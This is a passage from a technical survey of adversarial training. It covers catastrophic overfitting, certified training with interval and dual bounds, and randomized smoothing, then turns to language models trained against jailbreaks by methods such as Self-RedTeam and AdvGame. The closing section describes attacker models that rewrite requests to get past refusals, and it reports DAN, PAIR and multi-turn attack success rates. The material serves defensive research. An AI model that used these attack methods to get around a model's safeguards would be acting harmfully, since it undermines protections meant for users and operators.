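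*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the collapse. Pan trained an 18-layer network on plain FGSM attacks and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0, so the two had become unrelated. Finer measurements showed the directions drifting apart over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Testing with three-step PGD did not reveal the collapse, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

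Pan then compared the network's parameters with their moving average, which changes slowly and was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the parameters drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

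This explains well why training does not recover, but not why the network leaves the robust region. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 for all three seeds, which is too regular for random drift. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* offers a possible reason for the push. The 2026 paper likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. The attacker uses the right label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. A network that learns to use this clue does well on one-step attacks without being robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* adds that the collapsing network loses almost all the features it had learned to share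 between classes, though this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### Preventing the collapse

As a remedy, Pan keeps a running average of the model's parameters. After each update, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current parameters. At the end of every epoch, the training program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, training restarts from the average.

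Pan combined these resets with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Only one of the four runs with resets available needed any, and it recovered to 50.61% under AutoAttack. When Pan raised the threshold to 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94%. This is good evidence that a timely reset can save a run, but four runs are too few to show that it always will. The resets also failed on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

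Many other remedies exist. *SORA* (2026) sorts them by strategy, including stronger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same 18-layer network, 100 epochs and no extra data. The table shows some of them alongside Pan's later result:

| Training method | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
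|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 33 |
| N-FGSM (stronger noise) | 47.77% | 24.86% | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 44 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 |
| Pan's one-step method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 |

The best one-step methods now match PGD training in about half the time. Pan and Yao list PGD training at 50.49% on CIFAR-10 with averaging and 44.33% without it. The first figure is the fairer comparison because the fast methods also use averaging. The benchmark tests the best checkpoint of each run, so its results don't show any collapse that came later. Even so, Fast-AT's results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with about 0.2 for LIET.

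These methods make the attack less dependent on the model, but they don't remove the dependence. Each update uses at least one gradient from the current model or, in Free training, from the model one update earlier. Many developers also need a multi-step attack on the current model to notice a collapse. Pan's resets and the choice of the best checkpoint depend on such an attack too.

### Perturbations from earlier epochs

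*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reuses the perturbations that standard PGD training discards. Its method, ATTA, starts from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch, updates it with one or more attack steps on the current model, trains on the result and stores the updated perturbation.

Stored perturbations can be reused because a network changes little from one epoch to the next. Zheng and colleagues took perturbations from models up to three epochs old and compared their effect on the old and new models. The ratio of the two effects was above 0.93, whether measured by error rate or by loss. Perturbations from independently trained networks transferred less well. On CIFAR-10, perturbations built up over ten epochs, one step per epoch, raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack.

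Two things can make a stored perturbation useless:

- Early in training the model changes too fast. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discards its perturbations every ten epochs and starts again.
- Developers usually shift and flip the training images at random, so a stored perturbation may no longer line up with its image. ATTA records each shift or flip and undoes it before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

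Zheng and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 22.30% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 54.33% | 690 |

ATTA and one-step PGD both take one attack step per update, but ATTA's starting points carry over progress from earlier epochs, and the network it trains is more than twice as robust.

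The advantage over ten-step PGD is harder to interpret. One-step PGD and one-step ATTA do about the same work per batch, yet one-step PGD took three times as long, so part of the speedup must come from shorter training or other differences in the setup. ATTA trained for only 40 epochs and stopped soon after the learning rate dropped. Rice and colleagues later showed that PGD-trained models are also most robust at that point, so some of ATTA's lead in accuracy may come from stopping at the right time.

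The FGSM-PGI result in the controlled comparison is better evidence for reuse. It comes within 0.6 points of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. Like ATTA, FGSM-PGI uses an old perturbation only as a starting point and adds a fresh step on the current model. Without that step, training would be closer to the turn-taking of Balcan and colleagues, which lost robust accuracy even when the defender took only two or three updates per attack.

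### Perturbations from other models

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to prevent the collapse of one-step training. They trained several networks in advance, froze them, and computed one-step attacks on them. They then trained a new network on these attacks and on one-step attacks on itself. The new network could not weaken the borrowed attacks by changing the shape of its own loss, because those attacks did not depend on its parameters.

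Perturbations borrowed from another model, like any fixed perturbations, give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and this bound can become very loose as θ changes. In Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests, perturbations from a network without adversarial training did almost no damage to their robust network. Once a defender has learned to resist the borrowed perturbations, further training on them does little to make it more robust.

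Ensemble Adversarial Training did well against the attacker it was designed for, one who can't see the model and has to transfer attacks from another. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition for defenses at NeurIPS. But Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that networks trained this way did not resist multi-step attacks computed on the networks themselves. Under those attacks, they did about as badly as a network trained only on its own one-step attacks.

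Even the defense's protection against transferred attacks depended partly on which network the attacks came from. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) computed attacks on a more robust network of their own. These attacks lowered the defense's ImageNet accuracy to 47.1%. The previous lowest figure for transferred attacks was 66.6%.

Robustness to a fixed set of perturbations is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker, who searches for new perturbations after training ends. This matters most for defenses that train on fixed perturbations, because testing them on similar perturbations mainly measures how well the network learned its training set.

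### Perturbations built into the dataset

The most complete separation puts the result of the attacks into the dataset, so that ordinary training on it needs no attacker. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built such a dataset for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They began with an adversarially trained network and its internal features g(x), the values that the network computes just before its class scores. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it to solve

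$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The new image x_r keeps the label of x. It matches x in the features that the robust network uses, while other patterns in it no longer reliably indicate the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and attacked it directly with PGD. The budgets limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

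| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The data does transfer some robustness to the new network, even against an attack computed on that network. But at the larger budget, the new network keeps less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is also lower. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) re-examined this result in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* and concluded that robustness from ordinary training on prepared data is harder to achieve than it had seemed.

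Ilyas and colleagues still had to solve the attacker's problem. They needed the features of a robust network, which they got by first solving the usual nested problem, and their dataset stores part of that solution.

A developer could also search directly for the dataset D that produces the most robust network. The problem then has three levels:

$$\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_D,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_D\in\arg\min_\theta\;\text{training loss of }\theta\text{ on }D$$

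To judge a candidate dataset, the developer has to train a network on it and attack the network. Tsilivis and colleagues made this manageable by replacing the network with kernel regression, a simpler model that can be trained with an exact formula. They still had to attack the model that each dataset produced.

Later work combines robust datasets with dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) first trains networks adversarially and records how their parameters change. It then adjusts the synthetic images until ordinary training on them moves a new network's parameters along a similar path. Networks trained on these images are more robust than those trained on earlier distilled datasets. Their training needs no attacks because, as with Ilyas and colleagues' dataset,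 the developers already ran the attacks when making the data.

This can still save work if many networks train on the same small dataset, since the developer computes the attacks only once. But a larger dataset does not reliably make the networks more robust. According to a survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), networks trained on ordinary distilled data can be more robust than those trained on the original images when there are only a few synthetic images per class, but their robustness tends to fall as that number grows.

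## When can the inner maximization be removed altogether?

A developer can train without searching for attacks if a formula gives the worst-case loss, or an upper bound on it, directly from the model's parameters. For the linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues, a penalty on the weights, ε∑|w_i|, accounts for the worst-case attack exactly.

Deep networks have no such formula that a computer could evaluate quickly. Proving that no allowed perturbation fools a ReLU network is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Certified training therefore settles for an upper bound L̄ on the worst-case loss:

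$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\bar L(\theta,x,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \bar L(\theta,x,y)\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

This is a single minimization. PGD, by contrast, can underestimate the worst-case loss because it may miss the worst perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts. An exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that changed the prediction to a two.

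### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, for every neuron, an interval that contains all the values the neuron can take under attack. If the inputs to a linear layer have interval centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it can simply be applied to both ends of the interval.

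Take an input (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) and two neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The right class has score a + b and the only wrong class has score 1, so the negative margin is M = 1 − a − b. With a budget of ε = 0.4 per input, IBP goes as follows:

1. The attacker can move x₁ between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both have centre 1 and radius 0.8, so a and b lie between 0.2 and 1.8.
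3. Therefore a + b is at least 0.4, and M is at most 0.6.

The bound is positive, so IBP cannot rule out an attack, even though none exists. Neuron a reaches 0.2 only if x₂ = −0.4, and b reaches 0.2 only if x₂ = 0.4, so they cannot both reach it on the same input. Within this budget a + b equals 2x₁, so M is at most −0.2. The true worst-case cross-entropy is 0.60, and the interval bound on it is 1.04.

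Suppose both neurons compute ReLU(x₁) instead. M is the same as before for every allowed perturbation, but each neuron's interval shrinks to [0.6, 1.4], and the bound on M becomes −0.2. A defender who minimizes the bound prefers this second network, although the two are equally robust on this image. The second network also ignores x₂, which it might need to classify other images.

With more classes, the defender computes an upper bound M̄_j on the margin of each wrong class j and puts these into the formula for cross-entropy:

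$$\bar L(\theta,x,y) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\bar M_j(\theta,x)}\Big)$$

Each M̄_j is an explicit function of θ, so the defender can differentiate it like any other loss. The gradient already includes how the bound changes with θ, so the defender needs neither Danskin's theorem nor a separate response term.

The bounds also take little compute. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. They had to raise ε slowly from zero during training and also mixed in the clean loss, with a weight that fell from 1 to 1/2. The trained networks adapted to the bound so well that an exact solver, which takes far more compute, barely tightened it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the upper limit on error under attack was 68.44% with intervals alone and 67.96% with the solver.

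### The dual bound

Intervals discard the relations between neurons, such as the fact that a and b depend on the same x₂. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep some of them. Suppose the input ẑ of a ReLU lies between ℓ and u. If both limits are positive, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if both are negative, it returns zero. Only a ReLU whose limits have opposite signs is uncertain, and for this case they replace its kinked graph with a triangle:

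$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

The triangle includes outputs that the real network cannot produce, which can only help the attacker. But it makes all the constraints linear, so finding the largest margin becomes a linear program.

Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would still be too slow. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter therefore fix one permitted solution instead of solving the dual, and compute its bound with a single backward pass through a modified network, in which every uncertain ReLU multiplies by u/(u − ℓ). They obtain the limits ℓ and u in the same way, layer by layer. A poor dual solution makes the bound too pessimistic but, unlike a poor attack, can't cause the defender to miss a weakness.

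In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.4, both ReLU inputs stay positive, so the dual bound is exact. At ε = 0.6, the inputs range from −0.2 to 2.2, and the multiplier is 2.2/2.4, or about 0.92. Then a + b is at least 0.92 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.73, so M is at most 0.27.

| Budget ε | True largest M | Dual bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 1 |

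On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter trained a network with a 1.80% error on clean images and proved that no attack within the budget could raise the error above 5.82%. A PGD attack raised it to 4.11%, so the worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%. Training took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, mainly because computing the limits ℓ and u requires a pass for every input value and every uncertain ReLU.

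### What the bounds cost

The main drawback is lower clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. At ε = 2/255, clean accuracy was 91.27% with ordinary training, 88.67% with PGD training and 67.49% with IBP. At 8/255, it was 78.71% with PGD training and 48.51% with IBP.

The loss comes from the formula r′ = |W|r, in which each layer adds up the absolute values of its weights, as if the attacker could push every input in the most harmful direction at once. This overestimate of the attacker's power grows with depth. The defender can reduce it by making weights smaller or by giving up features that rely on one neuron cancelling another, but this regularizes the network strongly and removes useful features along with fragile ones.

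In return, the IBP network reaches a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255. This is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verification program proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. *CTBENCH* lists the PGD-trained network's certified accuracy as about zero because the verifier could not finish any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That network still scored 72.41% under AutoAttack, so the near-zero figure doesn't mean it is fragile.

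Mao and colleagues report that training with intervals has generally worked best, even though they are the loosest bounds. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds change abruptly as θ changes, which makes them hard to minimize. Poor tuning may also explain part of the gap. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched the training settings of each method much more thoroughly. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the intervals with linear bounds on each ReLU, then reached 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, five points more than IBP. At 8/255 it was still about a point behind IBP.

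### Mixing attacks with bounds

PGD gives a loss that is too low and IBP one that is too high, so several methods train on something in between. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe three of them:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α)L_PGD + αL̄.
- CC-IBP averages the margins instead, and then computes the loss.
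- SABR, an earlier method, finds an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.

All three bring back the search for an attack on the current model, though often with only one step. After training, they also rely on a stronger verifier called branch and bound. It splits the problem by whether an uncertain ReLU is on or off, bounds each part, and keeps splitting until it has proved every part safe or found an attack.

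De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best choice of α brings the mixed loss close to the true worst-case loss, which they estimated with branch and bound on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The best models had a training loss above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255, so α seems to work more as a control on regularization than as a way to estimate the worst-case loss.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a term to CC-IBP that trains the certified network (the student) to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one (the teacher). At 2/255, the teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student had 81.55% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy on the same 500 images.

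The table compares older and newer CIFAR-10 results on the full test set. SortNet is a network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change as the image changes. Kaulen and colleagues produced the two retuned rows.

| Method | Year | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
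| SABR | 2023 | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| IBP, retuned | 2026 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SABR, retuned | 2026 | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by 14 points since 2018, and clean accuracy by more than 11. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP certifies as many images as any of the newer methods except SortNet, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. Many of these figures are somewhat too high because researchers commonly tune settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse.

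SortNet's 40.39% is far below the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network scores under AutoAttack. The comparison is uneven because that network is much larger, was trained on far more images, and has no proof of robustness. On the seven-layer network at 8/255, the IBP version scored 35.48% under attack and the PGD-trained version scored 35.93%, although other adversarially trained versions reach about 42%. For a network small enough to verify, certified training therefore loses much more clean accuracy than robustness.

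Verification also takes a lot of compute. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their best SABR networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the ranking of the networks unchanged. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes such verification as a major bottleneck for further progress. Verification addresses the same inner maximization as an attack, so certified training only postpones the exact version of that problem until θ is final.

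### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of bounding the loss of the original one. Starting from any base classifier f, the developer builds a smoothed classifier g that predicts whichever class f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In the basic version, the developer trains f on images with the same kind of noise. The noise does not depend on θ, so there is no attacker in training at all. The guarantee comes afterwards, from a theorem in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If f gives the predicted class with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

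$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the prediction of g. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

The theorem works because a perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy images, and the shifted distribution still overlaps the original. For a given p, the most fragile base classifier has a decision boundary that is a plane perpendicular to δ. Even for that classifier, the probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. In effect, the proof solves an attacker's problem analytically, once, for all base classifiers with the same p.

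The certificate has several limits:

- It covers g and not f, so every prediction requires running f on many noisy copies of the image.
- It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is useful only if the prediction was right.
- The developer has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.
- Gaussian noise certifies perturbations by their Euclidean length, which suits small changes to every pixel badly.

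Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against changes of length up to 0.5. This covers a change of 127 levels to a single colour value, but only a third of a level per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes.

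The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if p is high. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows certified accuracy dropping sharply when the base classifier was trained only on clean images. Training on noisy images raises p. To raise it further, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacks the smoothed classifier during training and trains on the adversarial examples this produces. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its classifiers consistently beat all earlier ones with certificates against perturbations of bounded Euclidean length.

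Researchers therefore reintroduced the attack to enlarge the certified radius, although the certificate is valid without it. They must again compute the attack against the current θ, because each update changes the smoothed classifier. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), another method avoids the attack by training the smoothed classifier to maximize its certified radius directly. A developer can also put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, an approach that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on.

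### Replacing the attacker or ignoring it

Certified training, noise training and training on fixed perturbations can all run without a search for attacks, but they differ in what a low training loss proves. The test is whether the objective still bounds or equals the worst case for the current θ. We can make this precise by asking for a constant C, the same for every θ, such that

$$\text{worst-case error of }\theta\;\le\;C\times\text{training objective at }\theta$$

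For interval and dual bounds, C is 1 if the cross-entropy uses logarithms to base 2. When Gowal and colleagues give the clean loss a weight of one half, the other half of their objective is still the bound, so C is 2. MTL-IBP gives the bound a weight of α, so C is 1/α. At 8/255 the best α is around 0.5, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker. At 2/255 the best values lie between 0.001 and 0.01, which puts C between 100 and 1,000. The training loss then guarantees almost nothing, and any useful proof has to come from the verifier after training. SABR has no such constant for the full budget because it bounds the loss only inside its small box.

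Noise training passes the test for the smoothed classifier g. If a perturbation of length r can fool g on some image, then the base classifier f misclassifies noisy copies of that image with probability at least Φ(−r/σ). The average loss on noisy images is at least the average error on them, so C is 1/Φ(−r/σ), or about 6.3 when r and σ are both 0.5. Noise training has no such constant for f used alone, because random noise almost never produces the perturbations an attacker would find.

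PGD training meets the condition only when its search finds the true worst case, but it does search on the current model. Perturbations fixed in advance, including those built into a robust dataset, can fail the condition completely. In the one-feature example of turn-taking, the training loss was 0 in every round although the classifier was never robust, so no constant C satisfies the condition.

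## Does separating attacker and defender work for language models?

Developers also train language models against attacks, and the attacker is often another language model that writes prompts. Three recent methods, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, train the attacker and the defender together or in short turns. All three produce models that are harder to trick than the originals. It is less clear how much of this improvement depends on the attacker continuing to learn, and the defender still needs new attacks in all three methods.

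### Attacks written by a trained model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Prompts are made of discrete words, so an attacker can't change them by a fraction of ε as PGD does with pixels. The attacker starts from a plain request, called a seed, and rewrites it without changing what it asks for.

The inner problem is then a search over text, and its solution is a policy, a probability distribution over prompts. Let ρ(x | s) be the probability that the attacker turns seed s into prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability that the defender answers x with y. Both models learn by reinforcement learning or a similar method. They generate samples, a judge model evaluates the outcome, and training makes the better samples more likely.

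Most methods also penalize the attacker for moving too far from a reference model ρ_ref. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use the standard formula for the best attacker under such a penalty of weight β:

$$\rho^*(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_{\text{att}}\big]\Big)$$

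where R_att is the attacker's reward. The defender's policy π appears inside the exponential, so the attacker's solution changes with the defender, just as δ*(θ) does for images. Nobody can evaluate the formula directly, because that would mean scoring every possible prompt.

The two sides' aims are also not exact opposites. A chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, so the defender has to keep answering harmless requests. All three methods therefore include harmless seeds, which the attacker tries to rewrite so that they look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse.

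In all three, each player treats the other's outputs (the attacker's prompts or the defender's answers) as given, so neither update includes the response term from the bilevel gradient.

### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Their idealized game is zero-sum:

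$$\min_{\rho}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward r is −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. Their theorem says that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe, including prompts that the attacker never writes. The proof assumes that a bare refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and earns zero:

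1. Suppose that some prompt draws an unsafe response, with reward −1.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward in equilibrium is −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would get at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching. This contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only safe according to the judge. The proof doesn't fully match the practical method, where the defender must answer harmless requests. An appendix treats this requirement as a constraint on the defender and says the theorem still applies unchanged, but step 3 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids. The proof would need a defender that can already tell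 harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The reward combines two zero-sum parts, one for how harmful the response is and one for whether a refusal was appropriate. Each player also gets a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for keeping the seed's intent. At every training step, a frozen copy of the model writes attacks and answers them, and one update then trains the model on both roles.

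Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of Llama with its safety training removed. They started from 26,000 plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful, and the attacker rewrote half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. For the main baseline, they trained only the defender. Its training data apparently consisted of the same plain requests without any rewriting, although Liu and colleagues describe the data as static attacks.

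Both methods in the table also include ordinary instruction data to preserve conversational quality. Each cell gives the defender-only result first, then the Self-RedTeam result. DAN is a set of prompts collected from the internet that ask a model to act as if it had no rules.

| Model | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
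| Qwen2.5, 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 94.1% / 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, safety removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 89.4% / 80.6% |

Self-play clearly helps on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. It helps on DAN only for the model that started without safety training. Self-play used 50% more training samples than the baseline.

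Self-play made the 14B model much less useful unless it was combined with instruction data. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the 14B model won 36.9% of comparisons before training, 21.0% after self-play alone, and 38.1% after self-play with instruction data.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt to the model. One of these, PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the model's response. On the 14B model, self-play with instruction data cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack that spreads a request over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76% against the original model.

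### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models with separate rewards:

$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}-\beta\log\frac{\rho(x\mid s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)}\Big],\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

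The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum attacker can win too easily. It can score by making the defender produce gibberish, even though neither side learns anything about safety. (Robey and colleagues make a similar complaint about image attackers.) In AdvGame, the defender should steer away from harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, and the attacker scores when the defender does the reverse. Gibberish neither complies nor steers away, so it earns the attacker nothing.

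One training step goes like this:

1. The attacker rewrites each seed in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice.
2. For each prompt, the judge picks the better of the two answers.
3. The judge then picks the better attack by comparing the defender's better answers to the two prompts.
4. Both models update at the same time, making the winning texts more likely.

The texts come from a moving average of each model's parameters, so the attacks lag slightly behind the latest attacker. The loss blocks gradients from flowing through the sampling of prompts and answers.

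Paulus and colleagues state that the defender's problem is independent of the attacker, which would be a complete decoupling. This is true only of an ideal defender who can choose a separate best answer for every combination of prompt and seed. The real defender sees the prompt but not the seed, as they acknowledge in their derivation.

Suppose an ambiguous question can come from a harmful or a harmless seed. The defender should usually steer away from it if 80% of its appearances come from harmful seeds, and should usually answer if only 20% do. The attacker's policy determines that percentage. The defender also uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so improving its answers to some can make others worse, and which ones matter depends on what the attacker sends. Image classifiers have a similar limitation. If one could look up the right label for every altered picture, it would not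 need adversarial training.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of successful attacks. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, used here with attacks prepared in advance. Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
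| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| AdvGame, reinforcement learning on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

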